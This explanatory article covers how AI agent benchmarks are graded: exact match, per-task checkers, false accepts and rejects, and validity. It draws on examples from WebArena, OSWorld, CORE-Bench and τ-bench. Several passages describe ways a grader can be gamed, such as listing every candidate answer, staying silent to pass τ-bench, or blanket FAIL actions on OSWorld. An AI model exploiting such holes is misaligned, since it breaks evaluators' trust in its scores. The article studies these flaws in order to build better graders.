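# Per-task checkers and exact-match grading for open-ended AI agent tasks

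## Agents, graders and the two kinds of grading error

Exact-match grading and per-task checkers are two ways to grade an AI agent's work by program. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet program, together with the software that runs it. The software counts as part of the agent because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, testing an agent always tests the model and software together. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks, and usually publish the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that the benchmark's grader marks as successful. Exact match applies the same rule to every task and passes an answer only if it equals a stored one, usually after light clean-up of punctuation or capitals. A per-task checker is code that someone writes or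 assembles for one task to check whether what the agent left behind meets that task's requirements.

An open-ended task has many acceptable endings, so either kind of grader can be wrong, and the pass rate inherits its mistakes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks for web and desktop agents had recorded as failures. In 16 of them the agent had done the task and the grader had rejected it. Seven more were broken tasks, meaning that no agent could have completed them as stated. (The sample held only recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of how many recorded successes were wrong.)

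### One small task, marked twice

A task consists of an instruction, a starting environment and a criterion of success. For example, the instruction might be "Put the total of column C in a new sheet," and the starting environment might be a workbook of office expenses on a machine with a spreadsheet program. An agent might open the file, add a sheet named "Summary", enter a formula that sums column C, save the file, and reply, "Done. The total is $1,284.50."

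The saved workbook and the reply make up the outcome, which is whatever the agent leaves behind, such as an answer, a file, a code change or an altered database. The transcript is the full record of the attempt, including the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and, if the tester keeps them, screenshots. A grader is a person, a program or another language model that turns an outcome or a transcript into a verdict or score. A language model that grades is called a model judge. It may work from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for the one task, and mark each criterion separately.

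An exact-match grader compares the agent's reply with a stored reference answer, in this case "1284.50". Light clean-up might strip the dollar sign and the comma from the reply, but the extra words remain, so the strings differ and the attempt fails. This is a false reject, meaning a correct outcome marked as a failure. The same grader would pass an agent that replied "1284.50" but never added a sheet. Anthropic illustrates this gap between reply and outcome with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

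The author could instead write a twenty-line checker that opens the saved workbook, confirms that it has one more sheet than before, and searches the new sheet for a cell whose value is 1284.50. The good attempt passes, whatever the new sheet is called and wherever the total is. But a second agent might sort column C from largest to smallest before computing the total and leave the neighbouring columns as they were. Every amount may now be beside the wrong supplier. Sorting doesn't change the sum, so the new sheet is right and the checker passes the attempt, even though the expense record is ruined. This is a false accept, a wrong outcome marked as a success. The checker could catch it by comparing the old sheet with a saved copy, which is easy to add once someone has thought of it.

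A careful author also prepares a reference solution, a worked solution known to be correct, which in this case would be a finished workbook made by hand. Unlike the reference answer, which the grader compares attempts with, the reference solution goes through the grader as an attempt itself, to show that the task is possible and that the grader accepts correct work. This check would not have exposed the fault with the sorted column, because the author's own workbook would have had its columns in order.

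Names for the two errors vary. Many papers use "false negative" for a false reject and "false positive" for a false accept. Dong and colleagues use "evaluator false negatives". *EnvOS* (2026), which covers auditing agents that operate computers, uses "false rejections" and "false acceptances".

### Grading as two sets

S is the set of an agent's possible outcomes that satisfy the instruction, and P is the set that the grader passes. For a perfect grader, S and P are the same. A false reject is an outcome in S but not in P, and a false accept is an outcome in P but not in S.

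For exact match on the expense task, P contains every outcome whose reply reads "1284.50", whatever the state of the workbook. S contains every outcome with a correct new sheet and undamaged data, with almost any reply. The two sets overlap only where the workbook is correct and the reply reads "1284.50". A strict rule can therefore commit both errors at once, which makes "strict" and "lenient" poor descriptions of a grader. Loosening the rule to pass any reply containing "1284.50" enlarges P to include the first agent's outcome, but also the reply "1284.50, or possibly 1310.00". Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a rule that searches for the reference answer inside a longer reply has to withstand an agent that lists every possible answer. Reducing both errors together here requires a grader that inspects the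 workbook instead of the reply.

S is less sharply defined than the picture suggests. It may be unclear, for example, whether a total typed in as a plain number satisfies the instruction as well as a formula does. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, but people disagree even about short factual answers. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), two people judged 1,490 such answers and disagreed on 202. Anthropic also describes a harder case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5, on a simulated airline task, used a loophole in the booking policy to get the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen. The grader marked the attempt as a failure. Whether that was a false reject depends on whether the instruction bound the agent to the policy's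 wording or to its purpose, which more careful grader code cannot settle.

We also cannot infer much about a published score from the size of an error region alone, because the effect on the score depends on how often agents land in that region. A flaw that no agent reaches does not change the pass rate.

### Why agents are harder to mark than quizzes

In a multiple-choice test, S has one member, the letter of the right option, so a grader only needs to compare letters. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with agent tasks, where the outcomes are free text, code and edited files, and the environment can also cause failures.

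An agent can total the column with a formula, a pivot table or a short script. Anthropic reports that test authors often want to check for particular tool calls in a particular order, but it found such tests too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. It recommends grading what the agent produced rather than how the agent produced it. This works for most tasks, but Dong and colleagues note that a final state can look correct even though the agent broke a constraint along the way. If the instruction had added "without opening the payroll sheet", the saved workbook might not show a violation, and the grader would need the transcript to detect it.

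A task can also have many valid end states. The sheet can have any name, the total can sit in any cell, and it may or may not carry a currency sign. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask that a grader that compares states allow for every state a successful agent could produce. Rounding alone can make a careless comparison reject a correct answer. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results, Anthropic found a grader that penalised "96.12" because the stored value was "96.124991…".

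Unlike a quiz answer, an agent's work can also have side effects, such as the sorted column. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the grader check irrelevant parts of the environment, such as files that should not have changed, as well as relevant ones. The list of irrelevant parts has no natural end, and a checker can detect damage only in the places its author chose to record.

### From one shared rule to one program per task

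Graders range from generic to task-specific. Exact match against a list of stored answers is at the generic end. In the middle is a small library of functions, from which each task's writer picks some and fills in the values. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, uses such a library. For the name of the customer with the most cancellations, the grader applies `exact_match` with "Samantha Jones". For a request to look up a customer by telephone number, it applies `must_include` twice, once for the name and once for the email address. For a comparison of walking and driving times, it applies `fuzzy_match`, in which a language model decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. Other tasks change a website. When the instruction is to post a question asking whether one needs a car in New York, the grader fetches the latest post and checks that it is in the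 right forum and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

Two years later, *WebChoreArena* (2025) used the same protocol for more tedious web chores. The protocol is economical, but it can make both kinds of grading error. In the New York example, it would wrongly pass the post "Never rent a car in NYC" and wrongly fail "Do I need a vehicle in New York?"

At the tailored end, the author writes code for a single task. In *OSWORLD*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the functions that various benchmarks use to check the executed result. WebShop, a shopping benchmark, has one function for about 12,000 tasks, WebArena has five for 812, and OSWorld, their own set of desktop tasks, has 134 for 369. MiniWoB++, a collection of small web exercises, has 125 for 125. The count is a rough guide to tailoring, since a shared function with well-chosen values can fit a task closely.

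Tailoring a checker to one task doesn't guarantee accurate grading. *Environment Maps* (2026) compared WebArena's original task-by-task evaluation functions with a later framework that also inspects the recorded network traffic. The original functions had wrongly passed some attempts that contained formatting errors or facts the agent had made up. Code written for one task can cover that task's particular demands, but only if the person writing it includes them.

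### Where exact match came from

Exact match came to agents from question-answering tests, where its weakness was known early on. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, observed that reusable tests are fundamentally harder to build for question answering than for document search, because answers have no equivalent of a document identifier. Once an assessor marks a numbered document as relevant, any later search engine that returns that number can get credit for it. Two wordings of the same answer share no such number, and exact match in effect uses the wording as the identifier.

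Exact-match grading worked tolerably well in reading comprehension, where the passage limits what a system is likely to answer. *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 reading comprehension questions, counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of the stored answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. Human answers still scored only 77.0%, mostly because people included or left out inessential words ("monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough"). *Quasar* (2017) reported that its human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the stored answer was "zero", but said that comparisons between systems might still be meaningful.

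That defence assumes that the rule is about equally unfair to every system. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on twelve systems with 301 open questions. One version of InstructGPT, an early chat-style model that tends to answer in full sentences, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. Another version ranked second from last by exact match but first by human judgement.

Early benchmarks for web agents applied the same idea to actions. Mind2Web recorded one human demonstration for each of its more than 2,000 tasks, and its strictest score counts a task as done only if the agent reproduces every recorded step. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) gives a simple example of the problem. A shopper who wants black shoes in size 10 can set the colour or size filter first, but the recording contains only one order. Xie and colleagues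 object that such benchmarks all assume a single solution and penalise correct alternatives.

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, graded agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks in two ways. Their own agent completed 3.3% of the tasks when graded against one recorded solution per task, and 37.8% on the live websites, where a person judged each attempt. The ranking of two other systems reversed. FLAN-T5-XL led GPT-4 by 4.4% to 1.1% against the recordings but trailed it by 8.9% to 13.3% live. Those leads are only three and four tasks, so the reversal is suggestive at best. The rise from 3 tasks to 34 for Zheng and colleagues' agent is much larger. Not all of it is grading error, since an agent on a live site can also notice a wrong click and recover, and the team had to update or replace some expired tasks. But they attribute the gap largely to tasks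 having several workable plans, only one of which is in the recording.

### Outcome validity and task validity

So far the question has been whether a pass means that the agent did the task. Zhu and colleagues call this outcome validity, and in the picture above it requires S and P to coincide. They distinguish it from task validity, which is whether success at the task goes together with the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A score supports a claim about ability only if both hold. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found flaws of outcome validity in seven and flaws of task validity in seven.

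The expense workbook task can lack validity even if its checker is flawless. Suppose that another sheet in the file already displays the total of column C. An agent that copies that figure has followed the instruction and deserves to pass, but passing is no evidence that it can add up a column. Failure can be just as uninformative. Dong and colleagues describe a task that asked for a computer's battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data to read, so every agent would fail it regardless of ability.

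The best-known example is τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Some of its customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is then an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks without reading the ticketing rules, because it left the database unchanged. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

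Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity, but later in the paper they also count it against two of their checks on outcome validity. Both readings are defensible, depending on what the instruction required. If the agent only had to leave the booking alone, an agent that stays silent succeeds, and the task is too easy to be informative. But the grader accepted an incorrect outcome if the agent also had to tell the customer that the change was impossible.

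## Grading by comparison with a reference answer

A grader that works by comparison extracts the final answer from the agent's reply, normalises it by removing differences that shouldn't matter, compares the result with the reference answer, and returns a verdict. For the expense workbook, it might find "$1,284.50" in the reply, convert it to the number 1284.5, compare that with a stored 1284.5, and pass the attempt. If the grader extracts the wrong text, its verdict is unreliable even when the comparison itself works perfectly.

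### Extraction and clean-up

To find the answer, the grader needs a convention for where the agent puts it. Grading on MATH, a collection of competition problems, depends on the answer starting with "Answer:", according to Zhu and colleagues. An agent that hasn't been told this can lose the mark for a correct solution. Mathematical answers are also hard to match as strings, because the same number can be written as 1/2 or 0.5. Kydlíček and Gandenberger's Math-Verify (2025), an open-source parser, reads the answer as a mathematical expression instead. Zhu and colleagues report that Kydlíček and Gandenberger found that unstated assumptions about the answer's format had lowered measured performance by 5.3%. This loss doesn't reflect mathematical ability, yet it is enough to reorder a close leaderboard if the assumptions suit some models better than others.

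GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, asks the agent to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a number, a short phrase or a comma-separated list, so that the scorer can extract the answer. The scoring rule depends on the type of the reference answer. If the reference is a number, the scorer deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and checks whether the remainder is the same number. If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the scorer splits both answers into items, requires the same number of items, and compares them in order. For any other text, it ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation and requires the rest to be identical. GAIA calls this method quasi-exact match.

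Under these rules "$1,284.50" and "1284.5" both pass, but the clean-up also causes errors. If an agent writes the same amount in European format, "1.284,50", removing the comma turns it into 1.2845, and a correct answer is falsely rejected. If the reference is the match result "3-4", removing the hyphen turns it into "34", so an answer of "34" is falsely accepted. Both cases are rare, and a task author can avoid them by checking the reference answers both before and after clean-up.

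AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming questions about the live web, gives partial credit. A numeric answer gets less credit the further its ratio to the reference number is from one, and a text answer gets credit for the words it shares with the reference. An agent that reports a rent of $1,950 when the reference is $2,000 gets most of the credit, whereas GAIA's rule would give it none. Partial credit is reasonable when prices drift and a near miss is still useful. But the average score isn't a pass rate, and a wrong street name can get some credit if it shares a word with the right one.

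### Strings, substrings, lists and types

Whole-string comparison rejects every correct wording that the author didn't store. The usual fix is to store more wordings, and Zhu and colleagues ask authors to allow for equivalent expressions and redundant words. Sometimes there are too many correct answers to list. *Needle in the Web* (2025), a benchmark in which agents search for a web page that meets several criteria, can't grade by comparing URLs, because one article may appear under several URLs or on several sites. Voorhees and Tice found that free-text answers lack unique identifiers, and documents on the open web lack them too. The benchmark instead uses a language model to judge whether a page meets the criteria.

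Substring comparison passes any reply that contains the reference, even if the reply includes other words. It fails on negation, since "the order was not refunded" contains "refunded". It also fails when the reference is short. Zhu and colleagues found tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, whose required text was as short as "4". A plain substring test for "4" passes a reply that mentions 14 items or the year 2024.

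*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents on site designs from different eras, pairs `must_include` with a `must_exclude` function and requires all of a task's functions to pass. A task's author could require "refunded" and forbid "not refunded". The exclusion check catches only the wrong phrases the author anticipated, and in this example it would also reject a correct answer such as "not refunded at first, but refunded on 3 May".

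When the answer is a list, grading also has to account for order and completeness. *TimeWarp* has both an ordered and an unordered list comparison, and the task author has to decide which one the instruction implies. "The three best-selling products" could mean either. Ties are harder to notice. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries and the grader compares the results with those of a reference query. One question asks for the country with the smallest population. One correct query might return every country tied for last place, while another might return just one of them. Because the results differ, a grader that uses either one as the reference can reject the other.

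No comparison rule can detect that the reference is wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a recheck of a sample of BIRD tasks that found 11.65% of the reference queries incorrect. On those tasks, a stricter comparison makes the grader more likely to reject correct answers.

Comparison by declared type goes further than GAIA's three rules. The task author specifies that an answer is a date, an amount of money, a web address or a list of such things, and the grader converts both answers into a standard form before testing for equality. "3 May 2026" and "2026-05-03" then match without a list of accepted variants. But the conversion can misread an ambiguous answer such as "03/05/2026", which is a date in March to an American and in May to most Europeans.

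### WebArena and its revision

*WebArena* grades text answers with the three functions described earlier, `exact_match`, `must_include` and `fuzzy_match`. It uses `fuzzy_match`, which calls GPT-4, only for answers whose format varies, such as "2h58min", "2 hour 58 minutes" and "2:58". Two people annotated each question, and a third settled disagreements.

Zhu and colleagues found that this scheme overestimated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. They attribute the problem to string matching in their introduction, but give two causes in their detailed findings. The substring rule ignores whatever else a reply contains, so an agent can gain by listing many candidate answers. And nobody had adequately validated the model judge, which was supposed to make up for rigid string comparison. In one task, the agent had to work out how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to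 the airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted the agent's answer of 45 minutes plus 8.

WebArena's graders also make the opposite error of failing successful attempts. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four configurations and used page states, screenshots and action records to review every attempt that the original grader had marked as failed. They changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. In each configuration, they recovered between 9 and 14 successes, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The original grader had missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes in the corrected count. This fits Dong and colleagues' remark that rule-based graders of web tasks often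 have high false-reject rates.

Strict formatting was a common cause of correct runs being marked as failures, but Gan and colleagues also found runs where the grader missed a successful change to a website, and runs where the agent reached the correct result and then took an incompatible final action. String comparison therefore explains only part of the gap between the original and corrected scores. Because the review covered only failures, the corrected scores still include any runs that the grader wrongly passed.

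The missed successes also exaggerated the decline in one agent's results when its limit was raised from 15 steps to 25. The original grader recorded a drop from 49 successes to 43, but the corrected count fell only from 58 to 57.

*WebArena Verified*, a revision of the benchmark, targets both kinds of error. It audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired reference answers, and replaced substring matching with comparison by type. *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, a guide to the benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, describes a task that asks for monthly order counts. The agent answers "Jan", "Feb" and "March", with counts of 12, 7 and 5. The grader converts these to "january", "february" and "march", and 12.0, 7.0 and 5.0, which match the stored values. The revision reduced false rejects by about 11% for the one baseline agent evaluated. Because it changed instructions,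 references and comparison rules together, this figure doesn't isolate the effect of comparing by type.

The revised tasks also require an answer in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a page of release notes, explains why with a question that asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. One leaderboard agent replied with a sentence giving the street, town, county, state and postcode of Buffalo-Niagara airport, while other agents read "full address" differently. The revised task asks for a name, a state and a postcode. Its reference answer also lists Niagara Falls International, so the first agent's answer was incomplete in any format, and a dispute over how to write an address could easily have hidden the omission.

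The revision also removed the model judge, so some questions had to change. In one example from ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, a request for a product's main criticisms became a request to list all review titles with two stars or fewer. Exact comparison can grade the new question and will give the same verdict every time. But the old question required an agent to read reviews and pick out what mattered, while the new one requires it to filter by rating. If the benchmark is supposed to measure the first ability, the revision gained outcome validity but lost some task validity.

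For tasks that change a website, the revised graders check the recorded traffic between the browser and the site, which created a new way for correct work to be rejected. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that can act through a site's programming interface without clicking through pages. Baya can create the forum post a task asks for without sending the browser request that the grader checks for. The researchers kept the revised instructions but, to compare Baya fairly with browser agents, returned to WebArena's original outcome-based graders for many tasks.

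### CORE-Bench and the width of a tolerance

A grader that compares numbers needs a tolerance, and CORE-Bench shows how hard it is to choose one. In its tasks, an agent receives the code and data of a published paper and must rerun the analysis and report particular results. As the previous section mentioned, Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the stored value was "96.124991…". The absolute difference is about 0.005, which is roughly 0.005% of the stored value.

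The table applies several rules to three answers. The first is the correct value, rounded. The second, 96.21, swaps the last two digits of the correct value. The third, 96.9, could be another model's score, copied from the wrong row of the results.

| Rule for the stored value 96.124991 | Margin | 96.12 | 96.21 | 96.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0 | reject | reject | reject |
| Within 0.001% | 0.00096 | reject | reject | reject |
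| Within 0.01% | 0.0096 | accept | reject | reject |
| Within 0.1% | 0.096 | accept | accept | reject |
| Within 1% | 0.96 | accept | accept | accept |
| Equal after rounding to two decimals | – | accept | reject | reject |

The comparison function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, has a default relative tolerance of 0.001%, so an author who relies on the default would repeat the error. A tolerance of 1% accepts anything from about 95.16 to 97.09, a range that could easily include several competing models' results. The right tolerance depends on how close the plausible wrong answers are to the correct one. Rounding works well here if the task tells the agent how many decimal places to give.

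CORE-Bench's authors hadn't simply forgotten to allow for small differences. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the account they published in December 2025, they explain that they ran every task three times by hand and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next run's result. The standard formula for such an interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

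where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is a multiplier that is large when n is small. For three runs t is 4.30, so the interval extends about five standard deviations to each side. If all three runs give exactly the same value, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Any rounding then counts as an error. This is the failure that the authors report, on tasks whose results were fully deterministic.

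The same formula can also produce intervals that are too wide. If three noisy runs gave 95.1, 96.1 and 97.1, the standard deviation would be 1 and the grader would accept any answer from about 91.1 to 101.1. Three runs are too few to estimate noise well. A minimum width, set by the precision the task asks for, would have prevented the false rejections but would not narrow the wide intervals.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench and reached 95% after bug fixes and a change to a less constrained scaffold (the software that runs the model). The CORE-Bench team found that switching from its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, to Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78% before any grading changed. The team then regraded eight tasks by hand as correct and removed a ninth that depended on a dataset no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. About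 two thirds of the rise therefore came from the scaffold and one third from the regrading and the removed task.

That division depends on the order of the changes. A grader can wrongly reject only correct work, so the same corrections would probably have added less with the old scaffold, when the agent solved fewer tasks. The benchmark's developers note that the best agents scored around 20% when they built it, and that many of the grading faults became visible only when a stronger agent arrived. Besides the problems with rounding, several instructions were ambiguous, and Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that differed slightly from the intended one.

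The corrected score is also a poor basis for comparison with other models. On the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has 77.78%, with a manually validated score of 95.5% in brackets. The entry below it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold, has 62.22% and no manually validated score, though some of its failures may also be false rejects. The fair comparison is between 77.78% and 62.22%, even though 77.78% is known to be too low.

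### Stating the format in the task

The main remedy for false rejects is to tell the agent what the grader will check. Anthropic makes this a general rule for task descriptions. Zhu and colleagues include it in their checklist, where they credit GAIA for specifying its answer format in the task. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that if a task omits a file path the grader relies on, the test measures guesswork instead of capability. In WebArena Verified, the instruction that requests monthly order counts also asks for a list of objects with a "month" field and a "count" field.

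One objection is that the benchmark then partly tests whether an agent can follow formatting instructions. Zhu and colleagues accept this and count a breach of a stated format as a true failure. That is right if another program will read the answer, since a payroll system can't use a correct figure in the wrong field. It is less convincing if the published score is meant to measure how well agents find information on websites.

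ServiceNow's guide replies that modern models rarely struggle to produce valid JSON. This is persuasive for simple structures, and it probably answers the objection for the strongest models. The formatting failures that Gan and colleagues found aren't evidence against it, because their tests used WebArena's original grader, which doesn't require structured answers. But valid JSON can still contain a badly formatted value, such as a price with its currency in the wrong place. Smaller models may also lose more marks for formatting than larger ones, which would exaggerate the difference in how well they do the task itself.

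Instructions added to help the grader can also change the score by changing what an agent does before it answers. WebArena includes some impossible tasks, for which the right answer is "N/A", and tested GPT-4 with and without a hint to stop if a task seemed impossible. With the hint, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks, and its overall success rate was 11.70%, compared with 14.41% without the hint. GPT-4 is now an old model and the hint concerned when to stop, so the effect of ordinary formatting instructions may differ in size. Requiring a list might likewise reveal to the agent that the answer has several parts.

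A benchmark can reduce this problem by recording format failures separately. The log in ServiceNow's example keeps both the agent's raw answer and the normalised version, so a reader can see whether a rejected answer had the wrong value or the wrong format. The objection is much weaker for an agent that rarely makes format errors, but when these errors are common, a single pass rate doesn't separate them from wrong values.

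### When exact match is enough

Exact match suits a question with one objectively correct answer that has a standard form. Anthropic's example is a company's revenue in a given quarter, though the task should still specify the currency, unit and rounding. The task also has to ask only for that answer, not for changes to a workbook or database.

Within those limits, the method has advantages. *TimeWarp* favors its string and number functions because they are cheap to run and exactly reproducible, without the random variation of a model judge. This matters when training requires a very large number of verdicts. Anthropic adds that code-based graders are easy to debug. A person who disputes a verdict can look at two short strings and see why they differ.

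A good reference answer is also hard to guess. "Yes" is easy to guess, and a small whole number is only slightly harder. In Cybench, a collection of cybersecurity exercises, an agent that breaks into the target system finds a secret string, called a flag, and submits it as the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the tasks state the flag's format and that the flags are complex enough to prevent trivial guessing. Because the exercise's creator made up the flag, it has only one wording, unlike the answers Voorhees and Tice worried about. The grader only has to compare two strings, whichever route the agent takes into the system.

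## Writing a checker for a single task

In most computer tasks, the agent's reply doesn't prove success the way a captured flag does. If the task is to delete a website's cookies or tidy a spreadsheet, someone has to write code that inspects the machine to grade the result. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of desktop tasks by Xie and colleagues, laid out a design for this code that several later benchmarks build on.

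### How OSWorld grades a task

Every OSWorld task has a configuration file that controls what happens before and after the agent works. To set up the task, the benchmark software restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) to a saved state, downloads the task's files onto it, opens programs and arranges their windows. The agent therefore starts in the middle of someone's work, which is where people usually ask for help. Saving a complete machine for each task would take gigabytes per task, so tasks share saved machines and the file lists the remaining setup steps.

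When the agent stops, a post-processing step puts the machine into a state the grader can read. It may bring a window to the front, save an open file or restart an application. This step can affect the verdict. If it saves the spreadsheet, an agent that forgot to save still passes, which is fair only if the instruction didn't ask the agent to save.

A function called a getter then extracts the relevant part of the final state, such as the finished spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or the text in a window. Getters can be hard to write because programs store data in different ways. Xie and colleagues used a decryption tool to read account details from the email program Thunderbird, and they wrote an extension for the code editor VS Code that exposes its settings. For facts that change, such as a researcher's citation count, a stored reference answer would soon be out of date, so the getter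 looks up the current value on the web during grading.

Finally, an evaluator function scores what the getter returned. For office documents, it either compares the agent's file with a finished reference file or inspects one property, such as whether the top row is frozen. Comparison with a reference file may reject a correct workbook over an irrelevant formatting difference. If the function inspects only one property, it may accept a workbook even though the agent has ruined the rest of its contents.

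The task's author picks getters and evaluators from a shared library, fills in the values, and writes a new function only when no existing one fits. This lets 134 evaluation functions cover 369 tasks. By the same count, WebArena has five evaluation functions and GAIA has none, because GAIA's scorer only compares text and never inspects an environment.

Xie and colleagues report that developing and examining the evaluation took about two person-hours per task, and the setup took about one more. Over 369 tasks, the evaluation work comes to about 740 of the roughly 1,800 hours that nine computer science students spent on the benchmark. The two hours per task include trying the checker on test cases, which a later section covers.

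### Impossible tasks and partial success

Thirty of the OSWorld tasks are deliberately impossible. They come from real users' requests for features that the software had dropped or never had. The correct response is to issue a special action named FAIL, for which the grader gives full marks.

However, FAIL is easy to guess. An agent that issued it immediately on every task would score 30 out of 369, or 8.1%, while the best screenshot-only agent in the original study scored 5.8%. The problem can be worse within a single application, since 10 of the 26 tasks for the image editor GIMP are impossible. Leading agents now score above 80% on OSWorld, so the overall 8.1% baseline matters much less than it did in 2024.

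OSWorld's evaluators can also return a fraction for partial success. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps, shows how simple the arithmetic can be. For the instruction to turn on Wi-Fi and open a named app, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, give this checking code:

`(wifi_enabled() + app_launched(app_name)) / 2.0`

Each function returns one or zero, so an agent that does half the task gets half a point. If the phone's Wi-Fi were already on at the start, an agent could earn that half point by doing nothing. So the setup is as much a part of the checker as the test, and every AndroidWorld task has its own code for setting up, checking and cleaning up.

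AndroidWorld also fills in names, dates and other details at random, so one task can have a practically unlimited number of versions. The same checker must grade all of them correctly, including versions its author never saw. A task to delete duplicate entries, for example, would be trivial if the random draw produced no duplicates. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) says that AndroidWorld's setup code makes such accidents less likely, but notes that no automated process confirms that every version is possible and non-trivial.

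### A checker for deleting one site's cookies

In one OSWorld task, the agent must delete Amazon's cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a visitor. The checker below is for a similar, invented task: "Delete the cookies that bookshop.example has stored in the browser."

The checker's author first decides what to inspect. The best source is the browser's cookie store, because it holds the data the user wants changed. The agent's reply is poor evidence, and a screenshot of the settings page may show only part of a list.

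The author then lists the acceptable end states. The bookshop's cookies must be gone, including those of its subdomains, such as www.bookshop.example. Cookies from other sites must remain. New cookies are acceptable, because the agent may have visited a help page to find out how to delete cookies. The checker therefore cannot compare the whole cookie store with a stored reference copy, because the new cookies would make a correct run fail.

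In the pseudocode, the comment under each step gives the error that would follow from leaving it out.

```
restore(saved_machine)
    # Leftovers from an earlier attempt could cause either error.

plant_cookies("bookshop.example", "www.bookshop.example",
              "mybookshop.example", "news.example")
    # With nothing to delete, an idle agent passes: false accept.

before = read_browser_data()
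    # The checker cannot tell what the agent destroyed: false accept.

run_agent()    # by any route

close_browser()
    # The deletion may not have reached the disk yet: false reject.

after = read_browser_data()
    # The checker has only the agent's word for it: false accept.

if after has a cookie from bookshop.example or a subdomain:
    return FAIL
    # An agent that deletes nothing passes: false accept.

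if any other site's cookie in before is missing from after:
    return FAIL
    # An agent that clears every cookie passes: false accept.

if any bookmark or saved password in before is missing from after:
    return FAIL
    # An agent that resets the whole browser passes: false accept.

return PASS
```

The unrelated site mybookshop.example is there because its name contains the target's name. An agent might search the browser's list of sites for "bookshop" and delete every result, which would also sign the user out of the unrelated site. The checker's author can make the same mistake by testing for the substring "bookshop.example", which also matches the cookies of mybookshop.example. The checker would then fail a correct agent for leaving those cookies in place.

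The planted cookies also need expiry dates far in the future. Otherwise some might expire during the attempt, and the checker would attribute their disappearance to the agent.

The code doesn't check how the agent deleted the cookies. The agent could use the settings menu, the panel beside the address bar or a command that edits the cookie store directly. If the code also required a visit to the settings page, it would fail an agent that used either of the other two methods, even though that agent did what the user asked.

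A checker should test exactly what the instruction requires. It can accept wrong outcomes if it misses a requirement, and reject correct ones if it adds its own. To avoid both errors, an author can match every test to words in the instruction, and then every requirement in the instruction to a test. The tests that other sites' cookies and the bookmarks are still there are justified even though the instruction mentions neither, because anyone who asks for one site's cookies to be deleted assumes that the rest of the browser's data will be kept.

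In *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example of a missing test. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the points along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route. They also looked for checks so rigid that they marked down harmless differences in formatting. They loosened the check when the range of valid outputs was limited, and otherwise made the instruction more specific or removed the task.

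It helps to write the instruction and the checker together. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse et al., 2024) does this for tasks on ServiceNow, a platform companies use for jobs such as ordering laptops and recording faults. It generates each instruction from a template and fills in every value the agent will need. To grade a form, the checker queries the platform's database for the record the agent created and compares its fields with those values. When the task is to find a fact in the company's help articles, the checker accepts any of several listed versions of the answer, such as "8.5/10", "85%" and "8.5 out of 10". The instructions are longer and more explicit than most people's requests, but they leave little room for dispute about what the agent had to do.

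### Checking that nothing else changed

In software engineering, a program's postcondition specifies the changes it must make, and its frame condition specifies that everything else must stay the same. Xie and colleagues concede that OSWorld's checkers mostly test the postcondition. They found no efficient way to detect side effects across a whole computer, so their checkers do little to detect unnecessary damage.

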